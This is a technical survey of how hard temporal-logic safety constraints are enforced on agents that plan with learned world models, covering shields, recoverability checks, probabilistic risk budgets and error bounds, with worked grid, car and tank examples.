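# Hard safety constraints over loosely specified goals in agents that plan with learned world models

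## The two-part specification: a loose goal and a hard constraint

An autonomous agent that plans ahead, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car, can receive its instructions in two parts. The first is a loose goal, which describes the result the user wants. It can be vague, such as a photograph of the finished state or a sentence, and the agent scores it with a learned measure of closeness or success. The second is a hard constraint, which states exactly what must never happen on the way, even if allowing it would improve performance on the task. Researchers write the constraint in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states.

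The agent connects the goal and the constraint through a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe, or what state it will be in, after a given action. The agent uses these predictions both to find a plan that reaches the goal and to check whether that plan breaks a rule. Control engineers have worked with predictive models since the 1950s, and when they write the equations themselves, they can prove properties of the model. A world model that a neural network learns from recorded data has no equations they can analyze in this way. Errors in the network's predictions then carry over into the rule check, which makes it hard to tell what a safety proof guarantees.

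### Planning towards a photograph

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example of a planner that works from a goal image. Its encoder, a general-purpose pretrained vision network called DINOv2, turns a camera frame into a latent state made up of one feature vector for each image patch. The encoder stays frozen, and a transformer predicts the next latent state from the last few latent states and actions. Zhou and colleagues trained the transformer on recorded trajectories, without rewards or task labels, to minimize the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the actual next frame.

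Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a rollout. From one real frame and a list of imagined actions comes a chain of predicted latent states, ẑ₁, ẑ₂ and so on up to ẑ_T, and the system need not draw a single image along the way. To plan, it encodes the goal photograph as z_g and searches for the actions that minimise

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

which is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the encoded goal. The search follows the cross-entropy method: sample a batch of action sequences, roll each one out, keep the cheapest few, sample the next batch around those, repeat. The agent carries out the opening of the best sequence, takes a fresh picture and plans again. Control engineers call this routine model predictive control.

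The planner works well where the training data cover the task. Over 50 pairs of start and goal in each environment, it reached the goal 98% of the time in a simple maze and 90% of the time in Push-T, which involves pushing a block across a table. When Zhou and colleagues tested a pushing task with object shapes absent from the training data, the success rate fell to 34%, still well above that of every other world model they tried.

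A sentence can replace the photograph if a learned model converts it into a score. One option is a network that places texts and images in a common vector space, so the planner can score a predicted state by its distance from the encoded sentence. Another is a generative model that turns the sentence into goal images. Zhou and colleagues compared their planner with AVDC, a system of the second kind, which generates a video of the task from a first frame and a textual goal. The videos looked realistic but contained physically implausible jumps within a single time step.

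The cost C depends only on the predicted state at step T, so two plans with the same predicted end state get the same score, whatever they pass through. In an example adapted from an experiment in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm pushes a cube across a 3×3 grid. The cells are numbered row by row, from 0 at the top left to 8 at the bottom right. The cube starts in cell 0, and the goal is a photograph of the cube in cell 8. Cell 4, the centre, is off limits until the cube has visited a check-in cell, here cell 2. The photograph looks the same whether the cube went round the edge or through the centre.

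### Penalties and constraints

The obvious fix is to penalize each forbidden step, so that the planner minimizes the final distance to the goal plus λ times the number of violations. Waldner and colleagues gave one of their agents such a rule on a grid with cells 0.133 m wide, setting λ to half a cell width, 0.067 m. Suppose the planner looks two pushes ahead and compares two plans.

| Plan | Route | Final distance to goal | Violations | Total cost |
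|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4, 8 | 0 m | 1 | 0.067 |
| B | 0, 1, 2 | 0.266 m | 0 | 0.266 |

Plan A wins. The penalty worked as a price, and the progress was worth more than the price.

A designer could raise λ. No two cell centres on this grid are more than 0.376 m apart, so with λ at 0.4 the penalty for a crossing would always exceed any reduction in task cost. The planner would then choose a clean plan whenever the candidates included one, as a constrained planner does. But setting λ this way requires a known upper limit on the task cost. A squared distance between latent vectors has no natural unit, and its range depends on the encoder and the scene, so a λ that is high enough for one photograph may be too low for another. The two planners also differ when every candidate breaks the rule. The penalised planner still returns the candidate with the lowest total cost, while the constrained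 planner returns nothing and something else has to take over.

The best-known proposal for splitting an agent's objectives in two treats safety as a penalty rather than a hard constraint. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) described an agent whose cost is the sum of a trainable part, which can focus it on a subgoal, and an immutable part, which holds its basic drives and its aversion to damage and danger. A separate module sets the weights of the terms in both parts. In the lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) separates a task objective from a guardrail objective and applies the guardrail costs to the whole predicted trajectory, so they cover the route as well as the outcome. However, the agent still minimises both objectives, so enough progress on the task can outweigh any finite guardrail cost, even though nobody may rewrite the guardrail terms.

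### Rules about sequences

A hard constraint needs a language in which "not until" has an exact meaning. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, starts from predicates. A predicate is a basic true-or-false statement about one state, such as "the cube is in the centre cell". The logic adds operators that range over a trace, the sequence of states through which a system passes. Let c mean that the cube is in the centre cell, k that it is in the check-in cell and g that it is in the goal cell, and take a trace in which the cube comes to rest in cell 8 for good:

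| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| True predicate | none | none | k | c | g |

"Always not c", written G ¬c, is false on this trace because c is true at step 3. "Eventually g", written F g, is true because g is true at step 4. "Not c until k", written ¬c U k, requires k to be true at some step and c to be false at every step before it. Here k is true at step 2 and c is false at steps 0 and 1, so the formula holds.

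Now send the cube the other way round, through cells 0, 3, 6, 7 and 8. It never enters the centre, yet ¬c U k is false, because k never comes true. That is too strict for the example, where a cube that keeps out of the centre has no need to check in. Weak until, written W, drops the demand: ¬c W k holds if ¬c U k holds or if c stays false for ever. Both routes satisfy it, and the route 0, 4, 8 violates it at step 1. So the constraint of the running example is

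φ = ¬c W k

The choice of operator also makes φ a safety property, a kind of formula that machines can enforce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition, in which every trace that violates a safety property has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. For example, once the cube has entered the centre without checking in, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Simple safety properties concern one state at a time, like the paper's example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre. Checking others requires remembering earlier states, as with the rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds.

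"Eventually g", written F g, is a liveness property. No finite stretch of observation can refute it, because the cube may still arrive later. The formula ¬c U k combines safety and liveness, since it is equivalent to φ together with F k. Adding a deadline, as in "g within ten steps", gives a safety property, because a monitor can determine by step ten whether the requirement was met. The distinction matters for enforcement because a mechanism that blocks actions can block the one that would complete a violation, and no action completes a violation of F g. The example therefore uses φ only to forbid behaviour and relies on the photograph to specify what should eventually happen, since a cube that never moves also satisfies φ.

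A program can monitor φ with an automaton that has three states: locked, open and violated. The automaton starts in locked and stays there until the cube is in the check-in cell or the centre. It then moves to open if the cube is in the check-in cell, or to violated if the cube is in the centre, and never leaves that state. A trace satisfies φ exactly when the automaton never reaches violated.

The automaton records history that the cube's position doesn't show. A cube in cell 4 may be there lawfully or unlawfully, depending on where it has been. An agent that replans after every push therefore has to carry the automaton's state from each plan to the next. If it started every plan in the locked state, it would lose the record of an earlier check-in and keep the centre closed unnecessarily.

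Robots work with distances in metres as well as grid cells. Signal temporal logic replaces true-or-false predicates with inequalities on measured quantities, allows time windows on the temporal operators, and gives every trace a robustness score. The trace satisfies the formula if the score is positive and violates it if the score is negative, and the size of the score is the margin. At a single step, the score of "d is at least a" is d − a. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over all the steps in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

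Let d be the gap in metres between the cube's centre and the centre cell, measured along the axis with the wider gap and negative inside the cell. Suppose the world model predicts gaps of 0.07, 0.05, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.07 over five steps. Then "always d ≥ 0" scores 0.02. If the cube's closest approach to the goal is 0.01 m, "eventually within 0.05 m of the goal" scores 0.04.

The margin can absorb prediction error. If the predictions of d are off by less than 0.02 m at every step, the real trace also satisfies "always d ≥ 0". Much of the work on learned models is aimed at establishing such an error bound. A designer can also include the robustness score in the cost function, but this turns the constraint back into a penalty.

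### Two places to enforce a rule

A shield is a component that checks each proposed action against the constraint and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for it. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the agent corrects only its unsafe choices. When the cube is in cell 1 and the automaton is in the locked state, the list of safe actions includes pushes along the top row but not a push down into the centre.

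Looking one step ahead is enough here because the cube stays where the arm leaves it. But a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out. Its shield must rule out every state from which the fall is unavoidable. Engineers compute this set in advance from a finite, deliberately pessimistic model of the surroundings. For continuous systems such as vehicles and drones, the usual counterpart is a safety filter, typically built on a function that scores how recoverable a state is.

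Constrained planning checks the constraint during the search. The planner rolls out each candidate plan, evaluates the predicates on the predicted latent states, runs the automaton on the resulting sequence, and discards any plan that reaches the violated state. It then ranks the remaining plans by their distance to the photograph. In the two-push comparison above, it discards plan A and keeps plan B, whatever the value of λ.

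Both arrangements can fail. A planner that doesn't account for the rule will propose the push through the centre again each time the shield blocks it, so the cube may stay in its corner or move back and forth between neighbouring cells. A constrained planner can find a way around the centre, but it examines only the plans it samples, and only up to its horizon. A plan may therefore obey the rule for three pushes but leave the cube where any fourth push would break it. A designer can combine the two, with the planner avoiding most violations and the shield blocking those it misses.

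### From the model to the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of the guarantee that such systems aim at. It requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a quantitative bound that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper uses "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, whether or not these are safety properties as logicians define them. It places a trained black-box simulator at Level 1 on a scale of world models from 0 to 5, and a specification in logic whose terms rest on neural networks at Level 4 on a scale of specifications from 0 to 7. A planner that combines a learned latent model with a formula over learned predicates therefore rates fairly well on its specification but poorly on its world model.

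"Relative to the world model" is where the difficulty lies. For a proof about the predicted cube to hold of the real one, four things must be true:

1. The formula expresses what its author meant.
2. The system reads the formula's predicates correctly.
3. The model predicts the dynamics correctly.
4. A safe action always remains.

Even a formula as short as φ can fail to express what its author meant. Waldner and colleagues note that a ban on a cell may apply to the cube's centre or to its whole footprint, and may apply at discrete time steps or continuously along the path. The cube is 0.09 m wide, so a rule that keeps every part of it out of the cell is written "always d ≥ 0.045". The trace that passed with a margin of 0.02 fails this version by 0.025. With discrete time steps, one long push from cell 1 to cell 7 drags the cube across the centre but still satisfies φ, because the trace records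 only cells 1 and 7.

A probe, a small network that recovers the cube's position from the latent state, evaluates the predicates. The system makes a grounding error when it assigns a predicate the wrong truth value. In φ, some of these errors are much more serious than others. If the probe wrongly places the cube in the centre, the arm takes a needless detour or stops. If it misses a cube that is in the centre, the system allows one forbidden push. The worst error is a false check-in, in which the probe wrongly places the cube in cell 2. A single such frame moves the automaton to open, where it stays, so nothing bars the centre from then on.

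Even if the probe reads the predicted state perfectly, the prediction may be wrong. For example, the model may predict that the cube stops in cell 1 when the real cube skids into cell 4. Planners of this kind often give no warning of such errors. Huang (2026) observes in *VJEPA* that world models built on LeCun's joint-embedding design, which predicts latent states instead of images, are largely deterministic, meaning they return one future with no measure of uncertainty. In his lecture, LeCun suggests predicting a set of plausible futures and planning for the worst of them, but this helps only if the set contains what actually happens.

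Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much model error can weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model over n steps satisfies it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, this lower bound is about 60%.

The last condition is that a safe action always remains. The running example meets it because the arm can leave the cube alone, but doing nothing is not a safe option for a car at speed. Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the cube must leave the centre within five steps, and the arm must not move while a person's hand is on the table. If the hand arrives at the wrong moment and stays, the system will break a rule whether or not it acts. This last condition is the only one of the four that can be settled by a proof from the model alone, by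 working out which states have a safe continuation and never letting the system leave them.

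## Proofs that assume a correct model

The strongest guarantees for hard constraints come from proofs that assume a hand-written model is correct. These proofs assume nothing about the goal or how well the agent has learned its task, so the guarantees depend entirely on the model.

### Solving a game backwards

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from two automata. One comes from the formula, like the machine for φ with its states locked, open and violated. The other is an abstraction of the environment, a finite machine that lists what may happen after each action. It gives no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, so it may be small even if the environment has infinitely many states. But it must be conservative, meaning that it lists everything the real environment can do.

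Running the two machines side by side gives a game. The system picks actions, the environment picks among the listed outcomes, and the system loses if the formula's automaton ever reaches its violated state. To solve the game, a program starts with all the states that are not violations and deletes each one in which every action has some listed outcome outside the set. Those deletions may leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats the check until it finds no more states to delete. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if all its listed outcomes lie in that region.

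On the 3×3 grid, a game state consists of the cube's cell and the automaton's state. Seven cells can occur while the automaton is locked, since entering cell 2 opens it and entering cell 4 violates φ. All nine can occur once it is open. A single state represents every violation, bringing the total to 17. The arm can push the cube to a neighbouring cell or wait. The cube can also slip when pushed to the right out of cell 1, which normally takes it to cell 2 but may send it into the centre instead.

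The first pass starts with 16 states and deletes none, because waiting is always safe. But when the cube is in cell 1 and the automaton is locked, the shield still blocks the push down, which would certainly enter the centre, and the push to the right, which might. The cube therefore can't take the short route to the check-in cell and has to go through cells 3, 6, 7, 8 and 5. It makes no difference how rare the skid is, because the abstraction contains no probabilities.

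Suppose the slip is worse, and a cube in cell 1 may slide into the centre at any step, whatever the arm does.

| Cube's cell, automaton locked | Permitted with the first slip | Permitted with the worse slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | right, down, wait | down, wait |
| 1 | left, wait | nothing (state deleted) |
| 3 | up, down, wait | up, down, wait |

The first pass now deletes cell 1 with the automaton locked, and the second pass deletes nothing. The shield blocks the push from cell 0 to cell 1, even though φ allows the cube to be in cell 1. A shield that looked only one step ahead for violations would have allowed the push. After a check-in, cell 1 is harmless again, because sliding into the centre no longer breaks the rule.

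Alshiekh and colleagues work through their water-tank example in the same way. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The game for this example has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in under a second.

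### What the theorem covers

The theorem assumes that the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. Under that assumption, every run of agent, shield and environment together satisfies the formula, whatever actions the agent proposes, and the shield always has at least one action to permit. The proof follows from the construction. Every winning state has an action whose outcomes are all winning, and the shield permits only such actions. The winning region contains no violations, so the system never reaches one.

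In this argument, the agent only proposes actions. It could be a trained policy, an untrained one, or a planner whose goal is a photograph of the cube in the forbidden centre. The program computes the shield from the formula and the abstraction, so changing the photograph doesn't affect the shield or its proof. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. A planner that sorts its candidate plans by distance to the goal already has such a ranking.

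Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference. For every action the shield blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, where that action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. So nobody can safely loosen the shield without knowing more about the environment. However, the interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the abstraction includes a skid out of cell 1 that never happens in reality, the shield still blocks the push.

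The opposite error, omitting an outcome that can happen, is more dangerous. The game counts any run with an unlisted outcome as a win for the system, because otherwise the environment could always win by making an unlisted move. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing once an unlisted outcome occurs. For example, if a real cube pushed down from cell 3 can skid into the centre and the abstraction omits this, the shield permits the push and the cube can violate φ even though the theorem holds.

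Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that any method needs one if the permitted actions depend on the state. Their experiments suggest that the model can be crude. In a driving simulation on a 480-by-480-pixel field, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training. Later researchers have built shields from sampled data, which replaces the assumption that the abstraction is correct with a statistical assumption.

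The theorem also assumes that the shield evaluates its predicates correctly, and the experiments ensured this. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The learning agent saw only the screen, but the shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The result therefore holds for an agent that works from images only if the shield gets its values from another source.

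### Recoverability in continuous systems

Computing a winning region in advance becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, and it grows quickly when the state must include obstacle positions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) instead checks states one at a time while the system is running.

The method requires known, deterministic dynamics and a backup policy that keeps the system safe forever from some set of states, such as those in which a car is at rest or a quadcopter is hovering. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, started there, reaches this set within N steps without entering an unsafe state. The shield simulates the proposed action, then the backup policy from the resulting state. If that state is recoverable, the shield executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's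 action.

For example, a car driving at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. It starts 12.5 m from a wall, and the shield checks every tenth of a second, during which the car covers 1 m. The shield accepts the first proposal to keep going, which leaves 11.5 m, and the second, which leaves 10.5 m. It rejects the third, because 9.5 m would be too short to stop in, and the car brakes to a stop half a metre from the wall.

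The proof that this always works is by induction on time steps. By assumption, the system starts in a recoverable state. Suppose it is in a recoverable state now. If the shield accepts the proposal, the next state is recoverable, because the shield has checked it. If the shield refuses, the backup policy takes the first step of a recovery known to succeed, so the next state is recoverable too. Every recoverable state is safe, so the system is safe at every step.

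The safety argument again does not depend on the agent's policy, and the backup policy need not be reliable everywhere. Bastani trains part of the backup policy by reinforcement learning, which is acceptable because the shield relies on a recovery only after simulating it. A weak backup policy reduces performance but not safety. In one experiment, a cart had to move to the right while balancing a pole. With a backup policy that could only hold the pole steady near upright, the cart stayed safe but hardly moved. The full backup policy performed better. A policy trained on 200-step episodes was almost never safe by itself when run for 1,000 steps, but the shield kept it safe in all 100 test runs.

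The car example also shows that the proof depends on the model's braking figure. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², the car needs 11.1 m to stop. The shield still uses the dry-road figure, so it starts braking 10.5 m from the wall and the car hits it. Bastani assumes that the robot perceives obstacles accurately and leaves unknown dynamics to future work. Other researchers have since run backup policies inside latent world models.

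Even when the equations are known, the model used in a proof can differ slightly from the true dynamics. Bastani's method needs polynomial dynamics to find the region in which the balancing controller is safe. The dynamics of the cart and pole are not polynomial, so the experiment uses a polynomial approximation. The paper concedes that the formal guarantee then no longer holds, although it reports that the system remains safe in practice.

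### When outcomes are random

Both kinds of shield rule out any risk of violation that the model contains, which is impossible if gusts of wind can push a drone anywhere with some tiny probability. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) adapts the recoverability check to random disturbances with a known distribution. The shield simulates the backup policy many times, draws a box around the simulated states at each step, and requires the boxes to stay inside the safe set and end in a region where the system can remain.

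Li and Bastani prove that if the current state is recoverable with high probability, the next one very probably is as well. They note that this doesn't make an endless run safe, since each step brings another chance of a large disturbance. The method also needs many samples to give a tight guarantee. By the paper's formula, being 99.9% confident that a box misses at most 1% of outcomes takes about 630,000 simulated runs in a system with four state variables. The experiments used 1,500, for which the same formula guarantees only that each box misses at most about 16%. Li and Bastani also computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them elsewhere. They acknowledge that such shortcuts break the guarantee, although every shielded run in their experiments was safe.

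A designer might instead set a limit on the total probability of a violation and try to enforce it by restricting the risk of each action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of every outcome of every action.) In the paper's example, an agent passes through three stages, and the limit on total risk is 20%. In each of the first two stages, the agent can choose a cautious action with no immediate risk or a bold one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third stage carries an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster.

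- Cautious twice: 10%
- Bold once: 1 − 0.9² = 19%
- Bold twice: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

One possible shield blocks an action only if it would more than double the lowest achievable risk from the current state. At each of the first two stages, the bold action raises that risk from 10% to 19%, so the shield permits it, and the total risk exceeds the limit. To enforce the limit, the shield has to track whether the agent has already taken the bold action.

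Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is not. When an agent proposes the fatal action in the left room, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done in the right one. If the shield permits the action, it has to block the fatal action in the right room, which interferes with an agent that would choose the fatal action only in that room. If it blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would choose the fatal action only in the left room.

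Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield can both enforce the limit on every agent and never interfere with a safe one. At a limit of zero, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does both, so the conflict arises only when some risk is acceptable.

A shield can still enforce the limit if it fixes in advance where risk is allowed, for instance only in the left room. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if permitting any further policy would make it unsafe, and they prove that a saturated safe shield always exists. Their practical method works toward one by adding choices from a log of the agent's behaviour to the permitted set one at a time, keeping each only if the worst permitted policy stays within the limit.

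In a simulated delivery task, a drone agent that ignored safety had a 24% chance of ending in a bad state, above the 20% limit. The classical shield removed the risk but permitted only 21% of the agent's actions. A shield that checked each step separately permitted every action and left the risk at 24%. The shield built from the log permitted 66% of actions and reduced the risk to 20%.

Heck and colleagues update such a shield only between runs. Adding permissions during a run could allow the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, even though each version of the shield would be safe if it stayed fixed.

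These shields require a more detailed model than the classical shield does. The classical shield's abstraction only has to list the possible outcomes, whereas Heck and colleagues assume that the probabilities are known exactly. A shield that allows risk right up to the limit leaves no margin for error in those probabilities. In the three-stage example, if the first bold action carries a 12% risk instead of the assumed 10%, an agent that is bold only at that stage has a total risk of 20.8%, which exceeds the limit.

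### Temporal logic inside a planner

*Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds temporal-logic constraints to a planner that uses known dynamics. The planner works much like the cross-entropy search, but it averages all the samples, giving more weight to those with better scores, instead of keeping only the best few.

They first translate the formula into a barrier function h(x, t), built so that the formula holds if h never falls below zero. In one of their examples, x is a position on a line. It starts at −2, must stay at or above −4 for ten steps and must reach 0 or more within the first five. A suitable function is

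h(x, t) = min(x + 4, x + 5 − t)

with the second term dropped after step 5. (The paper uses a smooth approximation of the minimum that never exceeds the true one.) The second term acts as a moving wall. At step 0 it only requires x to be at least −5, at step 3 at least −2, and at step 5 at least 0. It turns "eventually, by step 5" into something the planner can check at every step.

The planner then looks for a control u that satisfies

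h(f(x, u), t + 1) ≥ (1 − α) h(x, t)

where f is the known dynamics and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The margin may shrink by at most the fraction α in each step, so it never becomes negative. Zhao and colleagues prove that a system which starts with h at zero or above and obeys this inequality throughout satisfies the formula. The theorem assumes that a suitable control exists at every step, which their construction of h does not ensure.

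Their algorithm doesn't enforce this inequality, because finding the nearest control that satisfies it is generally too hard in real time. Instead, it replaces h with a linear approximation around the current state, which makes the problem easy to solve but can allow unsafe moves. Suppose the rule is to stay within 3 m of the origin, with h = 9 − x², and the robot is at x = 2, where h is 5. For a move of 1.1 m, the linear approximation predicts a margin of 0.6, which is enough if α is 0.9. But the move takes the robot to 3.1 m, outside the permitted zone. Zhao and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't directly cover the algorithm and that perfect safety is not guaranteed, and they describe an optional, more robust version in an appendix.

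They do claim good performance in tests. They simulated a rover in four settings, with 20 trials each, and every completed run of the new method satisfied its formula. The hardest setting had 13 obstacles and a deadline. Two planners that put the robustness score into the cost function satisfied the formula in 55% and 60% of trials in that setting and took about 1,060 seconds per run, compared with 18 for the new method. In another setting, the cost function pulled the rover towards a goal it might not be able to reach without breaking the rules. A planner with fixed penalties failed every time, as one would expect if the goal outweighed the penalty. Still, 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

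Zhao and colleagues also planned 50 flights for a simulated quadcopter, and all 50 satisfied the formula when the drone followed the planned waypoints in a more realistic simulator. However, the drone's position seems to have been updated directly, which would leave the model of its flight largely untested. They leave uncertain dynamics to future work.

Another rover run ended early because no control within the rover's limits satisfied the constraint, and the 100% success rate for that setting covers only the other 19 runs. The planner reported the problem and did not execute an unsafe action.

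## Proofs for models learned with a statistical error bound

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a designer can estimate them from data. The estimates will be slightly wrong, so a proof about the learned model needs a second step that turns a bound on the model's error into a bound on the extra risk in the real world.

### From an error per step to an error per run

The usual measure of the model's error is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Suppose a push to the right from cell 1 moves the cube to cell 2 with probability 95%, leaves it in place with probability 3% and sends it into the centre with probability 2%. A model learned from data without any slips into the centre assigns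 these outcomes probabilities of 97%, 3% and 0%. The distance is half of 2% + 0% + 2%, which is 2%.

Let ε be a limit on this distance that holds for every state and action. Run the model and the world side by side, from the same start and under the same policy. Two distributions at distance ε share all but ε of their probability, so it is possible to link the two random draws in such a way that they produce the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the runs agree, the policy chooses the same action in both, and the argument applies again at the next step. After H steps, the runs still agree with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. Runs that agree throughout either both break the rule or both keep it, so

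|risk in the world − risk in the model| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

where each risk is the probability of a violation within H steps. The calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues is the special case in which the model's own risk is zero. With ε at 2%, the two risks differ by at most 18 percentage points over ten pushes and 64 over fifty. The simpler limit Hε gives 20 and 100, so it is informative only while the product stays small.

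### Why "always" is fragile

The bound grows with H because the real gap can grow too. Suppose the risk of violation at each step is 0.001 in the world and zero in the model. The chance of a violation in the world is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, and it approaches certainty as the run continues. Over an endless run, "always not c" therefore has probability 1 in the model and 0 in the world, although the two differ by only 0.001 at each step. A smaller error only delays the failure. At one in a million per step, the risk reaches 63% after a million steps.

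Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determine which formulas in linear temporal logic allow a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. The user picks a tolerance and a confidence level, and after finitely many samples the algorithm must return, with that confidence, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within that tolerance of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on these choices and on the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them. The paper proves that a formula allows this guarantee if and only if its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "Not c for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always not c", "eventually g" and the running example's φ do not.

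The argument uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g, and either action usually leaves it there. In the first environment, action 1 leads to a good state h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a bad state q with the same probability. The second environment swaps the actions. Repeating the right action eventually leads to h with certainty, and repeating the wrong one leads to q. But an agent that has never left g can't tell which environment it is in, and its chance of finding out in N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

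To fail with probability at most δ, the algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 5%, that is about 2,300 samples when p is 0.001 and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. Because p is unknown, no fixed number of samples is guaranteed to be enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this example. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

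One response is to change the objective. Several of those algorithms convert the formula into a reward with extra parameters, and the best policy for the reward becomes the best policy for the formula only as the parameters approach a limit they never reach. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such objectives as proxies for the true formula. The learnable objectives in its title are, roughly, those whose value can be determined to any desired precision from a long enough initial part of the run. A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition because late rewards hardly change the total, but "always" does not, because one late violation changes its value from true to false.

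A shield can keep the original formula because its task is easier than that of a learner that must be nearly optimal. It only has to ensure that whatever it permits is safe, and it may permit very little. If the robot has tried a push only a few times, a cautious shield can block it. This may be far from optimal, since the push may have been harmless, but it breaks no rule. In the two-environment example, neither action is known to be harmless, so a sound method would have to report that it can't build a shield. Yang and colleagues mention weaker guarantees of this kind among the ways around their theorem. An algorithm can return a policy together with whatever accuracy it has reached, even if that accuracy is too low to be useful, or it can use extra knowledge about the environment.

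### A shield for every model the data allow

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a cautious shield from samples. A simulator draws many next states for every state-action pair. For each transition, the method computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion that is valid even for small samples. The models whose probabilities all lie within these intervals form a set. If each interval misses the true probability with probability at most τ, and there are ψ transitions, the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

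The shield assumes the worst model in the set. For each state, a program computes β, an upper limit on the probability of violation when the agent acts as safely as it can and an adversary picks the probabilities from the set. In states that already violate the formula, β is 1. For every other state, the program computes the worst-case average of β over the next states for each action and keeps the lowest average. It repeats this until the values settle. As with the classical shield, each state includes the state of the formula's automaton, so the method covers any safety property.

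At run time, the shield tracks a budget, the probability of violation it can still allow. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns each possible next state a budget of at least that state's β. The shield accepts the choice if the worst-case average of these budgets is no more than the current budget.

For example, suppose the budget is 5% and the estimated chance that a certain push makes the cube slip into the centre is between 0.2% and 3%. The shield counts the push as a 3% risk. If the cube doesn't slip, the remaining budget is 2.06%. This is too little for a second push of the same kind, since two pushes carry a worst-case risk of 5.9%, though the agent could still make the second push with a probability low enough to fit the budget. A shield that relied on a single estimate of 1% would permit five such pushes, for a calculated risk of 4.9%. If the true risk per push is 3%, the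 risk of those five pushes is 14%.

Dividing the budget also avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues. In their coin-toss example, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. When the budget is divided, the agent has to commit to each room's share before the toss. With a limit of 50%, it can give the left room a budget of 100% and the right room 0%, which averages 50%.

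The main theorem states that if the set contains the true model, every policy that the shield permits satisfies the formula in the real environment with at least the required probability. If the confidence that the set contains the true model is 95% and the limit on violations is 1%, there is up to a 5% chance that the samples were misleading and the limit doesn't hold. Otherwise, at most 1% of runs break the rule. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove, under further conditions, that for any policy that is safe in every model in the set, some permitted policy earns almost as much reward.

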